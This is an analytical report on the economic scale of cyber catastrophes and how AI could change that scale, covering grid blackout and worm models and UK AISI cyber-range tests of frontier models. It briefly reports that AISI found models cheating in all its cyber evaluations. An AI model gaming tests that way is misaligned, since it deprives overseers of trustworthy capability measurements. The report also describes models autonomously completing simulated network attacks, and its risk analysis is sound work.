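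At the end of October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. That was roughly four times the previous record, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Profile's *Binance раскрыла, как хакеры несколько месяцев готовили кражу $6,34 млрд* (2026) reports Binance's later account that the thieves tricked an employee with a fake job interview, then used that person's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get at colleagues' login details. Nobody has confirmed that AI planned or ran the theft.

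The dollar figure exaggerates the disruption. Binance's partners froze about $3 billion of the stolen money. The Block's *Binance* (2026) puts the whole loss at about 4.4 per cent of the exchange's holdings, and Binance covered it from company funds and began reopening withdrawals on 1 November. Theft also transfers money rather than destroying it, whereas a factory never makes up much of the production it loses in five weeks.

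### Failures without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The two published estimates of the loss are $1.7 billion, from the analytics firm Cyence, and $5.4 billion, from its rival Parametrix. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers the lower estimate, partly because insurers told him that total losses were not much higher than the losses they had covered.

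The update spread so widely because customers' machines were set to accept it automatically. An attacker who took over such an update channel could reach as many machines without breaking into each one. NotPetya first spread in much this way, through Ukrainian tax software.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power within seconds to mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people. Voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one after another. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Operators restarted hydroelectric plants and drew power from France and Morocco. The Portuguese grid was working again by about midnight and the Spanish grid by about 4 a.m. Spain's main employers' federation estimated the cost at €1.6 billion.

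The $100 billion blackout, in which 100 million people lose power for a week, would be four orders of magnitude larger than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, according to *Threat Modeling*, a collection of risk studies by the research organisation GovAI. A rough calculation supports this. The blackout would total about 17 billion person-hours without power, about 12,000 times the Ukrainian attack of 2015, which caused at most 1.4 million customer-hours of outage. A household counts as one customer, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. The Iberian blackout was only about 30 times smaller than the $100 billion scenario, if it lasted ten hours for the average person. It shows that grids can fail across whole countries, but power there came back within a day because the equipment was intact.

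| Event | Reach | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | 1–6 hours | No agreed figure |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity | About 1 hour | No agreed figure |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 150 countries | Hours of spread, then repairs | $1–10 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | At least 65 countries | About 10 days to rebuild at Maersk | About $10 billion |
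| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel | About 6 days | $4.4 million ransom; no agreed total |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Medical claims and payments across the US | Weeks | At least $1.6 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | One carmaker and about 5,000 other organisations | About 5 weeks | £1.9 billion |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Over 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, two heat and power plants | No loss of electricity supply | No agreed figure |
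| French supermarkets, 2026 | About 700 stores | About 6 hours of heating | Possibly tens of millions of euros |
| Binance, 2026 | One exchange | About 3 days without withdrawals | $6.3 billion, nearly half of it frozen |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | 8.5 million machines | Hours to days | $1.7–5.4 billion |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 (accident) | Mainland Spain and Portugal | Up to about 16 hours | €1.6 billion |

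### The yearly cost of cybercrime

Ordinary cybercrime costs far more in a year than any of these events, but nobody knows the total. Published estimates run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the company's widely quoted prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025. A 2018 RAND model reached $22.5 trillion, about 22 per cent of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues, who compared 27 estimates for GovAI, explain that the model assumes every business loses the same share of revenue as firms in a database of unusually bad incidents. Another RAND model treats everything a company owns, including cornfields, as exposed to cyberattack.

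Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This is made up of roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repairs for businesses and other organisations, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

The business part of the estimate starts from a British government survey in which 43 per cent of firms reported a breach or attack in the past year, 16 per cent of those suffered a harmful outcome, and the worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. That works out at about $730 for every firm in the country. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, which they admit is a judgement call, then scale it up to all British firms, the public sector and finally the world economy. They also note that the survey got cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so including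 or missing one giant employer could shift the average a lot. In UK government research, the accountants KPMG put the average significant attack much higher, at almost £195,000. KPMG counted only attacks costing at least £500, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

The individual part of the estimate has an arithmetic problem. It relies on a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults that covered six kinds of cybercrime, so the result depends on what share of all such crime the six make up. Lukosiute and colleagues list that share as 14 per cent in 2024, down from 30 per cent in 2019, but their printed calculation divides by 30 per cent. Dividing by 14 per cent gives about $440 billion instead of roughly $200 billion and raises the overall total to around $740 billion. Their interval is wide enough to include this higher total.

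Even an accurate total would be a poor guide to national-scale failure. This one leaves out business interruption, loss of public services and deaths, which would make up most of the cost of a long blackout. It also combines the losses from many separate crimes. A 20 per cent rise would add $100 billion, a level that some AI developers have used to define catastrophe, but a country could absorb its share of that without suffering a blackout. Nobody could be sure the rise had happened. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to detect AI's effect in the totals, and suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software and changes in hiring at fraud operations.

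### A catalogue of catastrophes

In *Rewriting History* (2026), Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, lists 24 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, each of which affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. His estimates for the individual attacks add up to about $356 billion. Two worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for about $73 billion each. If these estimates are right, some cyberattacks have come close to $100 billion, contrary to the common view that none has.

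Both figures are probably too high. They follow estimates by Mi2g, a firm that gave no method for its figures and that other experts accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer generously takes that criticism as a sign of the firm's credibility. He is open about how rough the rest of the data are. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He took $2 billion as the top of the range, because it is the smallest whole number of billions that is plural, and settled on $1 billion. One of the five estimates he found for NotPetya was an off-the-cuff remark he had made himself at an insurance workshop. He set aside two others, both from RAND, of $3 billion and $57 billion.

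Some of the recent figures may be too low. His $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare matches an April 2024 forecast by its parent company of what the attack would cost it that year. The actual cost was about $3 billion. Neither figure includes the losses of clinics that went unpaid. The catalogue also excludes attacks on a single victim, however large, so it would leave out the Binance theft.

### The case for extrapolating from the record

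Johansmeyer finds the record reassuring. Fourteen of his 24 events date from 1998 to 2004, and an earlier version of the catalogue in The Loop placed about 93 per cent of the losses before 2009. He suggests that security has improved as the internet has matured. Natural disasters caused $635.8 billion in economic losses in 2024 alone, according to *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), well above the total for his whole catalogue. In *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer finds that states, the most capable attackers, have caused only about $40 billion of damage in 26 years.

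His explanation is stronger evidence than the trend. War on the Rocks sets out his idea that people can reverse most cyber damage. After Hurricane Ida, crews had to repair tens of thousands of physical sites and often had to clear debris to reach them. After most cyberattacks, the buildings, cables and machines still work, and engineers can restore the software. The quick recoveries in Ukraine and Iberia fit this explanation well. CrowdStrike fits less well, because even a harmless mistake with a known fix took days of manual work, and an attack that destroyed large transformers would not fit.

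The decline in losses is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on the early figures, which are the least reliable. Johansmeyer argues that exaggeration in his sources hardly matters, since even inflated losses are small beside those from natural disasters. This defends his claim about the size of losses well, but it doesn't show that losses declined. If Mi2g overstated the losses from SoBig and MyDoom several times over, much of the decline disappears.

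A bigger difficulty is that the losses are very uneven. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) examined a large database of incidents and found that 85 per cent cost less than $2 million, 1.4 per cent cost more than $100 million and 0.17 per cent cost more than $1 billion. The average was higher than nine out of ten losses because a few enormous ones raised it.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that the chance that a theft of personal data exposes at least V identities falls in proportion to 1/V^0.7. A breach ten times as large is only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much expected loss as the step below. Because the exponent is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, and doubling the years of observation multiplies the total loss by about 2.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity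 and Insurance Viability* (2021) found equally extreme tails in financial losses. The true average can't be infinite in a finite economy, but the average of past losses is a very poor guide to future ones.

In the 2022 data, losses above $1 billion were about one-eighth as common as losses above $100 million. If that ratio held for the next two tenfold increases in loss, about one recorded event in 40,000 would exceed $100 billion. With Maillart and Sornette's ratio of five, it would be one in 15,000. Both projections are rough, and there are too few losses above $1 billion to choose between them.

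The absence of any week-long national failure since 1998 is decent evidence against a high yearly risk, but it can't distinguish a moderate risk from a tiny one. If the chance of such a failure had been 5 per cent every year, there would still have been about a one in four chance of seeing none in 27 years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none falls to about 6 per cent.

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, when few people had the necessary skill. Antena 3, relaying a Financial Times article, reports that attacks on industrial equipment used to require highly specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning. The makers of Stuxnet spent years on it and built a physical replica of Iran's centrifuges to test it. If AI makes that knowledge common, the fact that people didn't attack when they lacked it is weak evidence of what they will do once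 they have it.

The record also leaves out whatever attackers have prepared but not used. In the same article, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, suspects that the top states are saving their best zero-days for later. Lukosiute and colleagues mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that in some cases had access to networks for up to five years before anyone discovered it.

Cybercriminals once generally avoided causing death or physical harm for fear of attracting the police, but shutting down services such as hospitals has since become common, according to *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026). The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber-extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Antena 3.

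That growth gives some support to both sides. Far more attackers are willing to disrupt essential services than in 2017. But extortion rose nearly fivefold between 2020 and 2025 without producing another NotPetya, let alone a week-long power outage, which suggests that a shortage of attackers was not the main thing preventing such an event.

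## Models of a hundred-billion-dollar attack

No cyberattack has kept a large country without power for a week, so estimates of the cost of such an attack come from models. Analysts imagine an attack, then multiply the number of people it affects by the length of the disruption and the loss per person per day. Some also estimate how likely the attack is, and how much more likely AI would make it.

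### The price of a day without power

In a July 2026 GovAI report, Matthew van der Merwe started from a $100 billion loss and worked backwards to a blackout that would cause it, which would leave about 100 million people in the US without electricity for a week. That is about 700 million person-days without electricity, with a loss of about $143 for each.

One way to judge the loss of $143 per person per day is to compare it with what those people would otherwise have produced. The United States now produces roughly $90,000 per person per year, or close to $250 a day, so the loss is a little under 60 per cent of current output. That seems reasonable, since some businesses have generators and others can make up part of the lost work later. The share is higher against older figures. Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) puts the 2013 output of a region of the north-eastern United States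 with about 93 million inhabitants at $4.97 trillion, or $146 per person per day, and a loss of $143 would be nearly all of that.

The 2025 Iberian blackout suggests a somewhat higher cost. Spain produces about €1.6 trillion a year, so the €1.6 billion loss that employers estimated equals about nine hours of national output. If the average Spaniard lost power for about ten hours, the country lost most of what it would have produced in that time. At the same rate, a blackout affecting 100 million Americans might cost $100 billion in four or five days.

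The exact price of a person-day hardly matters, because at any of these figures a $100 billion loss would require a blackout far larger than any recorded attack has caused. At $143 per person-day, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid would have cost at most $8 million, or perhaps $20 million if each customer was a household of two or three people. Doubling the price would halve the size of the blackout required, but it would still be thousands of times larger than Ukraine's.

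### Fifty damaged generators

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, estimates the cost of a hypothetical cyberattack. In the scenario, an unidentified group hires hackers who spend months getting malware into the control rooms of power plants in the north-eastern United States. The malware lies dormant, then damages 50 generators on a summer day. These are only about 7 per cent of the region's large generators, but others disconnect to prevent damage, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power.

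Power returns to about half of the area within three days. Parts of New York City go without it for up to two weeks, because the utilities do not know what wrecked the generators and are afraid to reconnect the ones that still work. The outage lasts longer in two more severe versions of the scenario.

| Version | Generators damaged | Weeks until 90% have power | Average days without power | Direct loss | Lost US output over five years | Insurance claims |
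|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 2 | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion | $21 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 3 | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion | $40 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $71 billion |

The middle version is about the same size as van der Merwe's blackout, at roughly 750 million person-days, and its direct loss of $130 billion is close to his $100 billion. The trillion-dollar headline figure is for the extreme version, and it measures the output lost across the whole US economy over five years rather than direct loss.

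The estimated cost depends more on the choice of measure than on most details of the attack. Each day that one person goes without power costs about $173 in direct losses in every version, and between about $690 and $800 in output lost over five years. At the middle version's rate for lost output, a blackout affecting 100 million people would reach $100 billion in less than a day and a half.

Even the direct figure looks high, because $173 is more than the region's entire output per person. It is high partly because the total includes losses to households, which don't produce anything for sale. Lloyd's also labels the figure as revenue at risk, and revenue can include the same goods several times as they pass between firms.

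The Cambridge researchers used a model of the economy to calculate the five-year loss. They assumed that the blacked-out area exports nothing and that its consumption and labour productivity fall by half. In the mildest version, 29.5 per cent of Americans lose half their consumption for 3.78 days, which cuts national consumption over the quarter by about 0.61 per cent. The researchers also included a fall in market confidence of 5, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the version.

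The fall in confidence is a guess about how people would react, though a real blackout might well frighten investors that much. The guess affects one of Lloyd's main conclusions, that indirect losses grow faster than the outage itself. Between the mildest and the extreme version, the average outage grows 3.7-fold and lost output grows 4.2-fold, but the researchers also made the fall in confidence four times as large. At least some of the faster growth in losses may therefore come from that assumption.

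Other methods may err in the opposite direction. *Power outages cost more than we account for*, from the American clean-energy nonprofit RMI, criticises a common measure called the value of lost load, which analysts typically estimate by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage. People who have never lost power for more than an afternoon may have little idea what they would pay to avoid losing it for a fortnight. The Star's *Why power outages do more economic damage than we think* (2026) summarises RMI's broader criticism that insurers concentrate on damaged property and miss losses that compound while the grid is down, such as spoiled medicine and transport problems far from the outage.

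The most important assumption in *Business Blackout* is probably that utilities would be cautious about restoring power. If they had restored everyone's power after one day, the direct loss at the same rate would have been about $16 billion. Whether the attack is a severe incident or one of the costliest disasters in American history therefore depends largely on how quickly engineers decide it is safe to turn the power back on. An attacker could try to keep them uncertain, and no economic model can predict how well that would work.

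The dollar totals also leave out much of what makes the scenario frightening. Older people die of heat in nursing homes, hospital generators fail, and a chemical leak into a water supply makes 10,000 people ill, but these harms add little to lost output and revenue. In the scenario, investigators never identify the attackers, so no one retaliates. If they had blamed a nuclear power, retaliation might have done more harm than the economic loss.

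Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable, but places it within the range of one-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to survive. The appendix uses a list of 1,102 American outages between 2002 and 2014 to estimate how often large outages happen, but one entry is obviously wrong. It records thunderstorms in July 2012 that knocked out 330,000 megawatts in a single region. Peak demand in that region and its neighbour together was only 194,000 megawatts in July 2014. The researchers used the 330,000-megawatt figure to estimate that 153 million customers had lost power, although only about 93 million people lived in the two regions.

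Entries like this make enormous outages look far too common. On the resulting curve, an outage as large as the middle version would happen more than once every 50 years. Even without these entries, the list would show only how often storms, fires and faults cut the power, and almost nothing about how often somebody will try to cut it on purpose.

### Dozens to hundreds of targets

Van der Merwe considers two ways attackers might keep 100 million people without power for a week. They could physically damage critical equipment, and the outage would last until engineers repaired or replaced enough of it. Manufacturers mostly build large transformers and generators to order, and a replacement can take months. Alternatively, attackers could trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. A cascade alone would seldom last long enough, because automatic devices disconnect most equipment before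 it is damaged. The attackers would have to keep interfering for days, against engineers who by then knew about them.

Hackers can in principle cause physical damage. In a 2007 test, US government engineers destroyed a generator by remote command, but they had first switched off the devices that would normally protect it. The hackers who cut power to part of Kyiv in 2016 also tried to disable protective devices, but failed.

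In van der Merwe's analysis, attackers on both pathways are limited by operational capacity rather than by a single narrow technical bottleneck. Operational capacity is the ability to coordinate diverse capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A team that could break into any company would still need to understand the control equipment at each site, predict how the grid would respond, and have everything ready at the same moment. If AI made one of these tasks effortless, the team would still have to do the others.

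Secrecy also gets harder as the number of targets grows. Suppose defenders at each site have a 1 per cent chance of noticing the intrusion and warning everyone else. Attackers who need 100 sites then have about a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden at all of them. If the risk of discovery is 3 per cent per site, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. In the Lloyd's scenario, a few power companies notice strange traffic, but they mistake it for a fault and do not tell one another.

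The attack in van der Merwe's model has to succeed at a great many utilities before any one of them raises the alarm. The Council on Foreign Relations judged it unlikely that security measures would thwart a determined and capable adversary. That may be true of any one utility without being true of the whole attack.

*Business Blackout* avoids most of the coordination problem by giving a fairly small team one piece of software that spreads through control rooms and works against about a tenth of the generators it reaches. About 150 companies generate power in the region, so the scenario's plausibility depends on how much equipment they have in common. The October 2026 attack on refrigeration controls in French supermarkets shows what can happen when hundreds of sites share a weakness. If many utilities relied on the same controller or the same remote-access supplier, attackers might need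 only a handful of targets instead of van der Merwe's hundreds. The amount of shared equipment on the grid could change the estimate more than a better AI model would.

AI might also help with coordination. Copies of an AI agent can work on many sites in parallel, and the attackers don't have to recruit them or worry that one will reveal the plan. But Van der Merwe thinks an AI system that could run such an operation for people of modest skill would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. He is unsure how AI would affect the most capable states, because they may already have the capacity, and the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them outside active conflict.

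Van der Merwe therefore considers the $100 billion attack a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed at that scenario alone. Developers use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A developer with a threshold this high might act only after its system had become dangerous in worse ways. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear qualitatively easier, so van der Merwe suggests they may make more useful thresholds. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to ten million people losing power for a week. An attacker could potentially cause such an outage by targeting the utilities around one or two very large cities instead of those across fifteen states.

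This is sensible advice for developers, but less reassuring for anyone worried about war. It is based on the view that a few governments may already be able to cause the larger blackout but are unwilling to.

### Worms and a single hard step

A worm finds its own targets, so its makers do not have to coordinate hundreds of intrusions. Halstead and Righetti chose to model worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data partly because the only especially hard step is developing the exploit. They use "elite exploit" to mean one that works against software on more than 10 million machines and takes control of a machine remotely, with at least administrator privileges and without the victim clicking anything.

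Halstead and Righetti's model breaks the risk into how many attackers could release such a worm, how many of those would be willing to, and how much damage it would do. The model accounts for AI in the first of these factors. They based most of the numbers on their own research and on a survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Both groups broadly agreed with them that elite exploits are much harder to develop than the rest of a worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

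The respondents compared two versions of 2026. In one, AI had stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, the respondents assumed that developers had released this AI as an open-weight model without safeguards.

With that extra help from AI, the expected damage from the first major worm of the year rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. Respondents also estimated the risk directly, without using the model's separate parts. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

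The most doubtful assumption is how many capable people would be willing to release a worm. The same survey put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If these are the moderately skilled hackers in the question, a quarter of them is 2,500 to 25,000 people. If one in 10,000 of those newly capable people released a worm in a given year, there would be anywhere from one worm every four years to two or three a year. If only one in a million did, there would be one every 40 to 400 years. Nobody can measure that fraction in advance, and people released worms around 2000 when security was weaker and there was less to lose by shutting down a network.

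Halstead and Righetti report that survey respondents broadly agreed on the size of the overall risk but disagreed substantially about the willingness of states and the abilities of mid-level attackers. Agreement on the total is weaker evidence when people disagree about its components, because their errors may cancel out. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti describe the results as guides to the order of magnitude.

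The expected damage also can't show how likely a $100 billion worm is. It rises by $1 billion a year with either an extra 10 per cent annual chance of a $10 billion worm or an extra 1 per cent annual chance of a $100 billion worm. A government preparing for the $100 billion worm would want very different defences, such as emergency supplies of computers and ways to run essential services without computers.

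Still, the worm looks like a more plausible route to $100 billion than the grid attack. A worst-case worm would have to do about ten times as much damage as NotPetya, whereas the blackout would have to be about ten thousand times larger than any that hackers have caused. Halstead and Righetti think modest changes to the code of WannaCry or NotPetya could have been enough to cause that much damage. But a worm's damage might be spread across dozens of countries, and most of the affected companies would reopen within weeks, so it could cost as much as van der Merwe's blackout without causing a national-scale failure anywhere.

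The survey also covered two ways to reduce the risk. Developers could keep the AI on their own machines, with safeguards against misuse, or they could give vetted defenders a four-month head start before releasing it openly. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both to help, but individual answers varied widely. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Others pointed out that the later open release would undo much of the benefit.

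The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, when the best AI models were good at finding flaws in software but weak at turning them into exploits. The median expert expected AI to give the specified level of help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic has since developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at exploit development, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They do not think AI had met their standard when they published, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it.

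### An attack on payments

In October 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Infosecurity Magazine reports a range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme. The United States would lose the most, at $1.1 trillion, followed by China at $470 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023). The American loss alone is slightly more than the total loss in the extreme version of the 2015 blackout scenario.

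These sums are enormous, but $3.5 trillion spread over five years is less than 1 per cent of world output. People would probably experience the loss as a financial shock followed by weak growth, and it is hard to tell from the figure how long anyone would be unable to buy food. A week-long nationwide payments failure could cost far less and be much more dangerous.

The probability estimate is harder to accept than the loss estimate. Lloyd's and Cambridge gave the attack roughly a 3.3 per cent chance, or one in 30 years, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. If that is the yearly chance of the $3.5 trillion version, the expected loss is about $117 billion a year. Three years of expected losses would about equal the combined losses from every attack since 1998 in Johansmeyer's catalogue of cyber catastrophes.

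The absence of such an attack so far does not refute the estimate, since a yearly chance of 3.3 per cent would leave about a 40 per cent chance of seeing none in 27 years. But there is almost no historical evidence for the estimate either. According to The Record, the British government's own research found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. Lloyd's, which pointed out that existing cover would meet only a small part of the loss, sells insurance against cyberattacks and so had a commercial reason to publicise a large figure. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but readers need more evidence to believe it.

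### Turning test scores into damage

In the worm model, AI makes one hard task easier. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, from ransomware to the disruption of infrastructure, in which AI could help at any stage. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE.

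They then tied these quantities to AI systems' scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine attack models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how attackers would fare with AI at a given score, discussed their differences and estimated again. The researchers drew thousands of random combinations of values from the experts' ranges to get a spread of possible yearly damage. They also used language models in place of experts to produce estimates for all nine attacks.

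In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. It raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per attack, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. This is some evidence against looking for one decisive bottleneck in every kind of attack, though it does not contradict Halstead and Righetti, who picked worms because worms seemed to have one.

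The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, but an estimate of how many people will take up hacking once AI makes it easier has no such limit. The uncertainty also grew as the AI tasks became harder. The language models tended to predict less extra damage than the humans did, and with more confidence, especially for highly capable AI. Most of the nine attack models use the language models' estimates, so the totals could be too low, unless the human experts were too pessimistic.

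Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They hope that published figures will let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a verbal judgement such as "high risk" does not. The test scores are a more basic limit on the method. Once an AI system can reliably do every task in both sets, later systems can't score higher, however much better they are at hacking.

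## Tests of how well AI systems hack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, often before their release, has built harder tests several times since 2023 as AI systems outgrew the old ones. It started by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at these challenges 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

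Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack uses many in sequence. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people can safely test attack skills.

### How a cyber range works

Experts build a small network with weaknesses arranged so that exploiting one lets an attacker reach the next. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, a goal and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. It then works alone, trying something, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Testers count how many steps it completes before the budget runs out.

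AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

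Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so luck could explain much of the gap between the two versions of Mythos. The rise in the average from 16 to 22 steps is better evidence of progress, because every run contributes to it.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", ends in an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failure shows little about whether the model could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT systems it had to get through first. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 also got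 stuck on those systems.

### A range with no planted route

These two ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months on a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. The network has three separately managed parts, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that watches for malicious activity. Nobody planted a way in, so the models had to find their own path to administrative control of the research systems.

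AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

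The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It matters more than the success rate because a model can solve a range with planted flaws by recognising one familiar weakness after another, whereas this test had no prepared sequence to recognise.

The models had unintended help from a misconfigured router, which let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The exercise therefore tested fewer of the range's planned defences than AISI wanted. But nobody had told the models about the mistake, and real networks also contain many mistakes.

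In the RAND scheme, an individual professional hacker has a budget of $10,000, which would pay for about 60 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI measures progress with "time horizons". It estimates how long a human expert would take to do each of a set of narrow hacking tasks, then calculates the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

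Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on tasks with help from ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR, a research non-profit, measures software engineering, a broader but related skill.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
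|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, hacking, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, hacking since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even AISI's faster trend predicted. In May AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. By December it called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

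It is hard to say how far above the trend the newest models are, because AISI's narrow tasks are too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of what they get on a range, because without the cap they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

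Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check both whether a model succeeded and how.

A longer horizon would not by itself show that an AI system could carry out a larger attack. If the horizon was 12 hours in spring 2026 and doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach 1,000 hours, about six months of one person's work, in late 2028. If it doubled every 8 months, it would reach 1,000 hours in the middle of 2030. Even then, the projection would describe one long hacking task similar to those in the tests, while the months of preparation in the Lloyd's blackout scenario involve a team and many sites with different equipment. AISI warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a law.

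### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI uses test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines two capability thresholds for hacking. A model at "High" could produce working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy intrusions into companies, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* summarises it. A model reaches "Critical" if it meets either of these conditions:

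- It can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

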